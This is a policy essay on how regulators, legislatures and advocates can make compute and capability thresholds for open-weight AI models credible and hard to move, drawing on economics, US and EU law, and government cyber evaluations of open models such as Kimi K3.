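In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that a government can do worse by its own standards if it always chooses the policy that is best at the time. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to live. If people were sure it would never build dams and levees there, they would build their houses elsewhere. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build on the flood plain and the government pays for the levees.

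Their other example, patents, is closer to open models. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to break its promise. Inventors who expected it to do so would invent less.

A regulator who wants companies to publish useful open models might promise not to restrict those trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The small company in the earlier example relies on this promise and spends $50 million training its model. When the model is ready to publish, the regulator decides that its risks slightly outweigh its benefits. Blocking the release looks right to her because the company has already spent the money, so her decision can no longer discourage it from training the model. But if companies had expected such decisions, fewer would have trained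 open models, including models whose benefits clearly outweighed their risks.

Kydland and Prescott work this out for a case with two periods. In simplified notation, the best policy to promise for the second period satisfies

D + E × V = 0

while the best policy to carry out when that period arrives satisfies

D = 0

D is the benefit to society, from the second period on, of making the policy slightly stricter. E is how much developers' first-period investment changes if they expect the extra strictness, and V is the value to society of slightly more of that investment. For useful open models, E is negative and V is positive, so D must still be positive at the best promised policy. The regulator would therefore gain in the second period by being stricter than she promised. The policy she promised and the one she would later choose match only if expectations don't affect investment or extra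 investment has no value.

This regulator is honest and considers the whole future. But by the time she decides, people have already made choices based on what they expected her to do, and nothing makes her take that effect into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found the result surprising because the problem arises even when the government isn't greedy and citizens' goals don't conflict. In the dispute over open weights, the parties' goals do conflict, and an election can replace the regulator who made the promise.

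The flood plain example also gives open-source developers some hope. If a regulator wants to restrict open models that thousands of companies already depend on, she may find it best to leave those models alone, just as the government found it best to protect the houses. That would help models already in wide use more than new ones.

### What a legislature can promise

In American law, one legislature cannot bind the next. In 1879, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Ohio's legislature could move the seat of Mahoning County from the town of Canfield, even though an earlier statute had "permanently established" it there. One justification is that every legislature has the same authority as those before it. Another, from John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport in a passage reproduced in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), is that an unrepealable statute would work like a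 constitutional amendment, which the Constitution allows only through a special procedure. So if Congress promised by law never to lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the next Congress could still lower it by an ordinary vote.

A president can undo a predecessor's order even more easily. As Salib (2025) notes in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, one of President Trump's first acts in office was to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. This also removed the order's 10^26 threshold. The change favoured developers, but it also showed that a threshold set by executive order offers little long-term assurance.

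Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that American law should drop the rule against legislatures binding their successors. They point out that all legislatures would still have formally equal authority if each could do this. Legislatures can also already pass laws that expire on a set date, which affects what their successors can bring about by doing nothing. Binding promises are useful too. A lender might charge a government less interest if repudiating the debt required a supermajority, and a developer might invest more if lowering a danger threshold required one.

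Some people defend laws meant to prevent repeal by a simple majority. An AI law of this kind might permit the release of any model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and require a two-thirds vote in both houses to change either the permission or the voting requirement itself. If the voting requirement did not also cover itself, a simple majority could repeal it and then lower the threshold.

A later Congress could still try to get around the law by redefining its terms, for instance by passing a separate statute that counts a teacher model's computation toward the total. Posner and Vermeule discuss a similar trick, in which legislators undermine a ban on bicycles in a park by declaring that two-wheelers made after 1900 are "shmicycles". They reply that courts and officials in many fields already have to detect disguised conflicts between laws.

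But Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched law against a later legislature, so a developer might be legally in the right and still get no help from a court. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) replied to them in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, and Posner and Vermeule's idea is still only a proposal. Legislators can make a change less likely without forbidding it, for example by changing who votes or handing the decision to another body. Levinson and Sachs (2015) compare this functional entrenchment with the formal kind. Such measures can make a threshold more durable but can't guarantee that it will last.

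### What an honest advocate can promise

An advocate outside government has even less control. She can't stop legislators from amending a bill she helped to write, or an agency from using another statute, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. She also can't bind other advocates or her successors.

A safety advocate should also want to stay free to change her mind. Suppose she promises never to support a threshold below 10^26 FLOP, and testers later find that a new model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP gives real help with a biological attack. If she keeps her promise, she must accept the release of a model that nobody can recall. If she always meant to break it in such a case, she was insincere when she made it.

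Regulators might have reason to keep a promise even when it turns out badly. Governments generally honour patents that prove costly to the public because they want inventors to trust future patents. The same reasoning could justify tolerating an open model that did modest harm, but hardly one that helped someone start a pandemic.

Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules allows the threshold to change, because a rule can make policy depend on things everyone can observe, such as test results. An advocate can therefore promise to support a lower threshold only if evidence she has specified appears. This would let her respond to a new danger while ruling out a change made merely because companies had already invested.

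### How one law can make the next one easier

Developers may also fear that the first law will itself make a stricter one more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will make one you oppose. He wanted to replace the metaphor with an account of how this actually happens.

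One of his examples concerns street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30% think they cost too much to install. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get 42% of the vote and fail, while a proposal for cameras without it would get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and all 60% vote to add face recognition. The voters who supported cameras but not face recognition have helped bring about the result they liked least.

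The table applies Volokh's main mechanisms to a law that sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Mechanism | How the law could lead to a stricter one |
|---|---|
| Lower costs | An agency has already hired staff, written tests and set up reporting, so covering more models costs less than starting from nothing. |
| Enforcement need | Developers avoid the threshold through distillation, and people who dislike seeing a law evaded vote to close the gap. |
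| Equal treatment | Some legislators would rather regulate all developers or none than keep an exemption for one group. |
| Changed attitudes | Voters who know little about AI take the law's existence as evidence that open models are dangerous. |
| Tolerance of small changes | Several small reductions attract less opposition than one large cut would. |
| Political power | Large companies publish fewer models, so fewer businesses depend on them and lobby for them. |
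| Political momentum | Legislators see that safety groups have won once and become less willing to oppose them. |

Lower costs seem the most plausible of these for AI, because testing advanced models takes expertise that an agency would have to build up. Volokh likewise thought the only fairly plausible ways for gun registration to lead to confiscation were by making confiscation cheaper or legally easier. He also suggests that laws change attitudes most on complicated subjects where few people already have strong views. Model weights are probably such a subject for most voters, though not for the people who build on them.

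Volokh argues that voters who lack time to study a bill can reasonably be warier of it if its backers are known to want something much stricter. Safety advocates may find this unfair, but by that reasoning, the Center for AI Safety's much lower 2023 threshold was a fair reason to look harder at SB 1047. Volokh admits that such wariness can make public debate worse. It can also defeat a law that most people would support on its own, because some of them fear what might follow.

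None of this shows that a stricter law will follow. Volokh complains in a later post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Slippery Slope June*, that people both make and dismiss slippery-slope arguments too categorically. Blocking a moderate law can also make a stricter one more likely if the public becomes angry that nobody has acted.

### When it makes sense to oppose the first law

A simple calculation can compare these risks. Assume that a law with a 10^26 threshold is in force, and that each year there is a 10% chance that someone tightens it enough to restrict the small company's models. The chance that this happens within five years is

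1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The 10% is invented for illustration, because past cases don't supply a rate.

Without the law, the company faces a different risk. After a serious accident or attack involving AI, legislators might hurriedly pass something harsher. If the chance of that is a each year, the chance over five years is 1 − (1 − a)^5. Opposing the first law is the better choice for the company if

(1 − (1 − a)^5) × H < F + 0.41 × T

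where H is what the harsh law would cost the company, T is what the tightened law would cost it, and F is the cost of the first law as originally written.

The small company's model is below the original threshold, so F is zero. If the tightened law would cost the company $10 million, its expected loss from accepting the first law is about $4.1 million. If the harsh law would cost it $30 million, the company should oppose the first law only if it thinks the chance of the harsh law within five years is below about 13.7%, or 2.9% a year.

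The next table gives this break-even point for other values. The last column is for a larger company that must also comply with the original law, which costs it a fifth as much as the tightened version would.

| Cost of the harsh law compared with the tightened one | Oppose if a is below (F = 0) | Oppose if a is below (F = 0.2 × T) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 17.1% |
| Twice as much | 4.5% | 7.0% |
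| Three times as much | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Five times as much | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Developers who expect legislators to overreact badly after an accident therefore have a reason to accept a moderate law now. Those who think such an accident is very unlikely, or who expect a mild response, have a reason to oppose the law.

Whether the company should accept the first law depends largely on whether that law would prevent the harsh one. If the risk of an accident leading to the harsh law is the same either way, the company does better by opposing the first law. If the first law makes accidents less likely, or reassures legislators after one, the case for accepting it is stronger. The calculation also assumes that the company's opposition would decide the outcome, and it leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

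### Whether this is an objection to every law

A 10% chance of tightening could count against any AI law, because legislators can amend all of them. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, criticises objections that "tip easily into fully general objections", meaning ones that would apply to any law. He was writing in June 2025 about critics who complained of vague terms, limited enforcement budgets and burdens on small companies in SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, which the state has since enacted. Salib did not discuss the fear that a threshold would be tightened, but his criticism fits it well.

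He thinks someone who rejects a bill like these should be able to describe a better one and have reason to expect legislators to offer it. Otherwise the likely result is a worse law or none. California's experience only partly supports him. The final version of SB 53, which followed the veto of SB 1047, did not give the Attorney General power to adjust it, so opponents might prefer it in that respect. No major AI accident had happened in between, so the case doesn't show whether opponents would have faced a worse law after one.

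Salib also argues that there was no need to block the first good state law, because Congress could still override state laws later if bad ones spread. Volokh anticipated this kind of reassurance, arguing that the people who could stop at a moderate law today may not be the people who decide tomorrow. Salib is right that Congress would have the power to step in, but a developer also has to judge whether Congress would use it.

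An open-source developer can answer the charge by making her objection specific. She could say that a particular bill lets an agency lower the threshold without a vote, identify which of Volokh's mechanisms worries her, and name an amendment that would win her support. If no amendment would win her support, she probably objects to any restriction on release, as Howard does.

### What advocates can still do

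An advocate can't promise what the law will be, but she can commit to how she herself will act. She can say publicly what evidence would lead her to support a lower or higher threshold, and which reasons she would reject, such as competition with China. Developers could then check her later positions against what she said.

A safety advocate's criteria will be more credible if she opposes bills that violate them, by name and while they still have a chance of passing. Amodei's public opposition to a ban on Chinese open models came close to this. Opposing a bill from an allied safety group would be better evidence of sincerity, because she could lose donors, friends and influence by doing so. Someone who secretly hoped for a much lower threshold would be reluctant to help defeat a bill that set one. And if voters judge bills partly by who backs them, as Volokh expects, her support for a moderate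 bill would become more reassuring.

A safety advocate should also make it easy for critics to hold her to her word by keeping her old proposals available, including embarrassing ones, and admitting when she has changed her mind. If she abandons her criteria without new evidence, she will find it harder to persuade anyone next time.

Even modest success would matter to the small company. If such efforts halved the yearly chance of tightening to 5%, the five-year chance would fall from 41% to about 23%. If a harsh law would cost the company three times as much as a tightened one, the company would then do better to accept the first law if it thought the yearly chance of a harsh law was above 1.6%, down from 2.9%. Nobody knows whether advocates have that much influence. Volokh leaves open whether long-lived interest groups could make reliable deals of this kind with one another and with legislators,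 even though a later legislature could overturn them.

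## Drafting a law so that its threshold is hard to move

No legislature can make a threshold permanent, but the drafters of an AI law can decide who must agree to a change, how long it takes and which models it affects. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal, make different choices. The US Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited exports of AI chips and of the weights of advanced closed models. The department withdrew the rule that May, but it protected open weights more explicitly than any of the four laws does.

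None of the four laws forbids publishing model weights. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must take steps such as testing it, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. A law that restricted open release would need stricter provisions, but its drafters would face the same questions about who can move the threshold.

| Text | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Who can change the threshold |
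|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None, and the Commission can also designate models below the line | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26, including fine-tuning | As in California | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |
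| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26, including fine-tuning | As in California | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2029 |
| US diffusion rule (withdrawn) | Over 10^26, closed weights only | More capable than the best open model | The Commerce Department |

### Europe's delegated power

Under the current wording of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the EU's threshold by delegated act when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is secondary law that the Commission writes under a power in the main Act. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months, and either body can extend that period by another three. Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, so a member's absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting.

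The Commission's power has a weak expiry date. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97*, the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end.

In Europe, the 10^25 threshold only partly determines which models face the stricter duties, because crossing it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer above it can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no such risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. An open model could therefore come under the stricter duties because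 it had become popular, even if the threshold stayed the same.

The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. If a lower threshold put an open model in that category, its developer would lose the exemption and take on the duties for systemic risk.

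### Advice without power in three American states

California's SB 53 leaves the threshold to the legislature. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to "make recommendations about whether and how to update" the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consult the open-source community, among others, and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can check it. The benchmark comparison in the April 2024 text of SB 1047 would have done badly on all three criteria.

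These instructions apply only to the department's advice. Legislators can ignore its recommendations or lower the threshold further than it suggests. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow, so a lower federal threshold could lead it to recommend a lower one for California.

To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope and raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). But in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature warns that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be needed.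 A developer who fears that the first law will lead to a stricter one can cite that warning.

New York and Illinois adopted similar definitions. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, calls for a new state office to include "recommended updates to this article, if any" in its annual reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) calls for similar recommendations from the state's emergency management agency but doesn't let the agency change the definition itself.

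Unlike the Illinois agency, New York's office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Under this wording, the office can't replace 10^26 with another number, but it could impose more requirements on developers above the threshold and might try to settle by rule what an unclear part of the definition means.

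### The diffusion rule's comparison with open models

The diffusion rule didn't control published weights. American export regulations had long excluded most published technology, and the Commerce Department treated published weights the same way. The rule would have required licences only for the weights of closed models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were more capable than the best open model.

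Under this comparison, whenever a developer published a better open model, the department would automatically have stopped controlling closed models that were no better than it. The department based this on marginal risk. Better open releases could only relax the control, whereas SB 1047's early benchmark comparison would have covered more models every year.

But the department wrote the rule without a vote in Congress and withdrew it the same way four months later. It could instead have kept the rule and removed the exemption for open weights. An open-source developer who worried more about the department than about Congress would have been safer with a weaker promise in a statute.

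### What each device can and can't do

These texts contain several devices for making a threshold harder to move. The table lists them along with court review, which applies to all of the texts in some form. It describes each device in general terms because drafters can make most of them stronger or weaker.

| Device | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
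| Number fixed in statute | An agency changing the number alone | A new law, or a new way of counting | High, since a wrong number stays until legislators act |
| Second condition, such as cost or revenue | A lower compute threshold reaching small developers | Open models from large companies, and changes to the condition itself | A cheap but dangerous model escapes |
| Recommendation without power | A change without a vote | Legislators ignoring the advice or going further | Some delay, though legislators hear when a number is out of date |
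| Legislative objection | A change that a majority actively opposes | A change that legislators overlook or can't agree to block | Low, usually a few months |
| Automatic adjustment | Officials choosing the moment and size of a change | A bad formula, or disputes about its inputs | High in an emergency |
| Expiry date | A power or restriction continuing out of habit | Renewal, especially if it happens by default | A rule that people still need may lapse |
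| Protection for released weights | A new number applying to an old model | The next version, and orders under other laws | Officials lose some control over a model that proves dangerous |
| Court review | A change that exceeds an agency's powers | Changes under a broadly worded power | Delay and legal costs for both sides |

The US Congress can't copy Europe's legislative objection. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision, because Congress can make such a decision only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. American drafters can instead have an agency propose a new threshold that takes effect only if Congress passes it. The old threshold then stays in force if Congress lacks the votes, whereas under an objection procedure the new one would.

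A revenue condition and a cost condition also protect different people. SB 1047's cost floor depended on what a developer spent on a particular model, so it would have exempted a cheap model made by Meta. Under a revenue condition, the same model can be subject to the heavier duties because of Meta's revenue, so the condition does little for people who build on Meta's models. The condition also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a small laboratory could lose its protection when a large company buys it.

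The New York and Illinois definitions don't adjust the $500 million for inflation. If prices rose 3% a year, $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the laws would slowly cover smaller companies without anyone deciding that they should.

### A tenfold cut after an incident

Suppose that in 2027 criminals disrupt a city's water supply using a modified open model that was trained with slightly less computation than the local threshold. Officials then want to cut the threshold tenfold, to 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. The small company from the earlier examples has published a model that took 5×10^25 FLOP and $50 million to train, and its revenue is far below $500 million.

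In Europe, the company's model is already above the threshold, so lowering it would affect developers of models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission could adopt the lower threshold, which would take effect three to six months later unless Parliament or the Council objected. After an attack on a water supply, few members of Parliament would want to vote to keep the old one.

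The wording of Article 51 would probably protect developers better than that vote. The European Commission may amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and an attack doesn't by itself change the state of the art. The Commission has said that updates are meant to ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". A threshold of 10^24 would hardly do that, and a developer could ask the EU's courts to annul the change on those grounds. The Commission could reply that the attack had revealed how much better training methods had become, and judges might well defer to it on a technical question.

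The Commission might avoid the argument by designating the model that the criminals used. That would probably also be the better response, since it would place new duties on the developer of a model known to be dangerous without affecting other models of the same size.

In California, the Department of Technology could only propose a lower threshold in its next report, and in Illinois the agency's first report isn't due until 2029. Legislators could act sooner. In New York, they introduced the amendment to the RAISE Act on 6 January 2026, and it passed the second chamber on 11 March, about nine weeks later, according to Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at the firm Wiley. Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed the changes with legislative leaders, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), so the amendment was easy to pass. After an attack, a stricter amendment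 might be easy to pass too. Fixing the threshold in statute stops an agency from changing it alone, but it gives much less protection when most legislators are frightened.

If all three states cut the threshold to 10^25, the revenue condition would spare the small company the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. But the company would still become a "frontier developer", a category that depends only on computation. When it released its next model above the threshold, it would have to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would also have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for these failures apply only to large developers, so the immediate burden on the company would be small.

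The cut would affect Meta or Nvidia more, because they would take on the full set of duties for any new model between 10^25 and 10^26. They might respond by publishing fewer models of that size, which would leave the small company and its customers with fewer models to build on.

None of the three laws expressly exempts older models when the threshold is later lowered. New York defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, so lowering the threshold could make a company a frontier developer because of a model it had already published. The company wouldn't have to file a report for that release, but it would have to report a serious incident involving the model. Illinois's definition uses "trains" instead, which a court might or might not read as excluding past training.

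New York's office couldn't lower the threshold, but it could try to add reporting requirements for developers already covered. A bill introduced in May 2026, the New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026), would also have the office set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks. If it passed, the office might respond to the attack by making those standards very demanding for open releases, and large developers would then face a much stricter law at the same threshold.

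Open-source advocates also have more legislatures to worry about than they did in 2024. A developer can't keep published weights out of a single state, so a strict law in any state could affect its decision to publish. If each of the three legislatures independently had a 10% chance a year of tightening its law, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. As before, the 10% is only for illustration.

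Had the diffusion rule survived, its exemption for published weights would have kept the small company's model out of scope at any threshold. Its comparison with open models would also have reduced the cut for closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. If that was the best open model and officials judged capability by training computation, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have extended the control only down to 3.8×10^25, a 2.6-fold cut instead of a tenfold one. But Commerce officials who wanted the full cut could have deleted the comparison in the same notice.

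Under an automatic formula, the officials could not change the threshold themselves. If the formula lowered it threefold a year to keep pace with better training methods, a tenfold reduction would take 25 months. This would prevent an overreaction to the attack, but also a justified reaction if the attack showed that many similar models were dangerous.

A temporary cut seems the best compromise for that case. A statute could let an agency lower the threshold at once for, say, six months, after which the old number would return unless the legislature confirmed the new one. A short delay is easier to justify for open models than for most products, because a developer who has to wait can still publish its weights later, but nobody can withdraw weights released during a long legislative debate.

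The statute would have to make the cut to the threshold lapse by default, unlike the EU's delegation, and stop the agency from reissuing it without new evidence. Otherwise the agency could renew a temporary restriction indefinitely. Even with those limits, some developers would lose money or customers during the delay, and the legislature might confirm a bad cut because its members didn't want to be blamed for the next attack.

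Drafters could combine this with protection for weights that are already public. A clause might require a model to meet only the threshold in force when its developer first published it. The small company could then keep its current model out of the new rules, though not its successor. The clause could still let officials order hosting sites to remove a model linked to a specific serious harm, such as the one the criminals used, without applying the new rules to every older model.

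### How clauses against evasion bring discretion back

All of this assumes that everyone agrees how much computation a model took. Methods such as distillation make that agreement unlikely. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways to get a better model without using more training computation as the law counts it. Writing about the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, they recommend counting rules for each:

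- **Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning starts to improve a language model's general performance noticeably, by about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training computation. They would count it when it exceeds 15%.
- **Reusing another model.** Distillation and related methods can save up to about ten times the computation, and they would have regulators take that saving into account.
- **Model expansion.** A developer can enlarge a trained model and continue training it instead of starting again. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the computation.
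- **Running the model for longer.** Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation to produce answers can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training. For mathematics and coding the saving can be larger still.

The table applies these figures to the small company's model, assuming that regulators count the computation each technique saved. Each row covers one technique used alone.

| Technique | How 5×10^25 FLOP might count | Over 10^26? |
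|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that adds just over 15% | 5.8×10^25 | No |
| Distillation | Up to 5×10^26 | Yes, if it saved more than half |
| Model expansion | 6.3×10^25 to 2.1×10^26 | Yes, if it saved more than half |
| Much longer running | About 5×10^27 | Yes |

If an agency credited distillation with saving ten times the computation, rather than, for instance, one and a half times, the effect on a distilled model would be the same as cutting the threshold tenfold. The agency could do this without amending the number or getting a legislature's approval. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings, so even fair officials would have to use judgement.

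New York tried a more specific clause and then dropped it. The RAISE Act, as Hochul first signed it in December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 5×10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the main threshold. Officials could have applied the clause fairly easily if they could find out which teacher model the developer had used. But the Act applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computation in total. The small company had spent $50 million, so it would have been exempt until a few more models of the same size took it over that figure.

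The amended Act has no distillation clause. It counts the computation used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Illinois's law uses the same words. Someone who trains a new model on the outputs of an old one hasn't obviously modified the old one, so the definition probably leaves out the computation used to train the old one. But neither law defines "material". New York's office might try to define it by rule, while in Illinois the question would go to the Attorney General and the courts.

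The clause on fine-tuning also raises the question of whether people who build on open models count as frontier developers. Suppose a start-up spends $500 fine-tuning an open model that took 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train. The total is above the threshold. New York's definition counts the computation "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the start-up isn't a frontier developer, because it used very little itself. Illinois' definition leaves those words out and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It probably means the same thing, but New York's wording is clearer.

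The European Commission answers some of these questions in guidelines. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a smaller variant of a large model as a general-purpose AI model if the larger one was, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). That is a sensible response to developers who shrink a model to escape the rules. But guidelines don't go through the procedure that lets Parliament and the Council object to a delegated act, so the Commission can change its advice on applying the threshold more easily than the threshold itself. The courts still have the final say on what the Act means.

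Drafters can't remove this discretion by listing every technique in the statute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention three others they didn't examine: compressing a model, connecting it to software tools, and choosing the best of several answers. Developers will find more. A law that counts only the listed techniques gives developers certainty until a new one appears, and then it exempts models it should cover.

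Drafters can still limit the discretion. A statute could let an agency add a technique to the count only for models whose training starts after it publishes the rule, so that a model's official total could not jump partway through a project. It could also cap the combined effect of all such adjustments. If they could at most double the count, the small company's model could never count as more than 10^26 FLOP, which is at the threshold but not above it. Anyone planning a model of that size or smaller would know in advance that no new counting rule could bring it into scope. The drawback is that a developer who cut computation tenfold through distillation would see its count only double, and could keep a considerably more capable model under the threshold.

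## Independent assessors and who trusts them

Drafters can limit officials' discretion when a threshold is based on a count of training operations. They can do much less to limit discretion under a capability threshold, because its effect depends on who tests the models and judges the results.

Developers could decide for themselves whether a model is below the threshold, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but few seem equipped to. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) sets out four standards for evaluating open-weight models and applies them to 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. An independent assessor, meaning a body other than the developer, could do the testing instead, but open-source developers would then have to trust the assessor not to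 move the threshold.

### From test results to a release decision

The two government bodies that tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 were the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They reported a few days before K3's weights were due to come out, and gave no opinion on whether Moonshot should publish them. But their report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is a useful example of the choices an assessor has to make on the way to such an opinion:

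1. It chooses a threat. UK AISI and CAISI chose hacking.
2. It chooses tests. They used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.
3. It decides how hard to try. K3 could use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at the simulated attack. A larger allowance, better tools or retraining for hacking might have taken it further. UK AISI acknowledges that its tests may slightly understate what open models can do, because it does not tune the models for them, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).
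4. It chooses a baseline. To judge marginal risk, the assessor has to decide which existing models and tools an attacker would otherwise use.
5. It decides how much extra help is too much.

Technical skill helps most with designing tests and drawing out a model's capabilities. How much extra danger to accept is a question of values, so a security official and an open-source developer could agree on every test score and still disagree on the answer.

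### How the same results can pass or fail

On average, K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that had been best at hacking in June, reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of their ten.

K3 also beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, by 32% to 24%. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

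Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that gives attackers "substantially more help than they can already get". The table shows six illustrative rules an assessor might use to apply those words. None of them comes from UK AISI or CAISI.

| Rule the assessor applies | K3's result | May Moonshot publish? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 steps beyond the best earlier open model | 6 steps beyond | No |
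| At most 10 steps beyond the best earlier open model | 6 steps beyond | Yes |
| No further than the leading closed models | 11.5 steps behind | Yes |
| No complete attack in ten attempts | 1 complete attack | No |
| Complete attacks in fewer than half of attempts | 1 in 10 | Yes |
| No arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | None | Yes |

An assessor that switched from the 10-step rule to the 5-step rule would lower the threshold without a legislative vote or any change to the text of the law.

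The baseline is probably the easiest of these choices to dispute. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their safeguards off, but the public can only use them with the safeguards on. If the safeguards work, attackers can't use the capabilities that got the leading models to step 28.5, and GLM-5.2 is the fairer baseline. If attackers can get round the safeguards, K3 adds much less to what they can already do. The assessor may not know whether the safeguards work. In April UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version.

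Chance matters too when there are only ten attempts. If K3 really succeeds 10% of the time, the probability of seeing no complete attack in ten attempts is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for its true success rate. A second assessor could therefore easily have passed it under the same rule that failed it. An attacker could also try more than ten times. At a 10% success rate, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But the test was a simulation with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and on a real network the first failed attempt might alert someone.

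Publishing K3 also raised the baseline for the next model. Under the 5-step rule, a successor could now reach step 22, twice as far as GLM-5.2. An assessor worried by this might keep measuring from GLM-5.2, but a developer could fairly object that everyone already has K3. A regulator could avoid some of these arguments by publishing the baseline, the permitted increase and the number of attempts before anyone runs the tests.

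### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. It began with three DeepSeek models in September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking that December (CAISI, 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 (CAISI, 2026).

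| Models | Design | Main results on capability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, some private, with four American models for comparison | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks, plus a test of political censorship | 40% on the hacking test Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5, but slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics test |
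| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them held out from the public | About eight months behind the leading American models |

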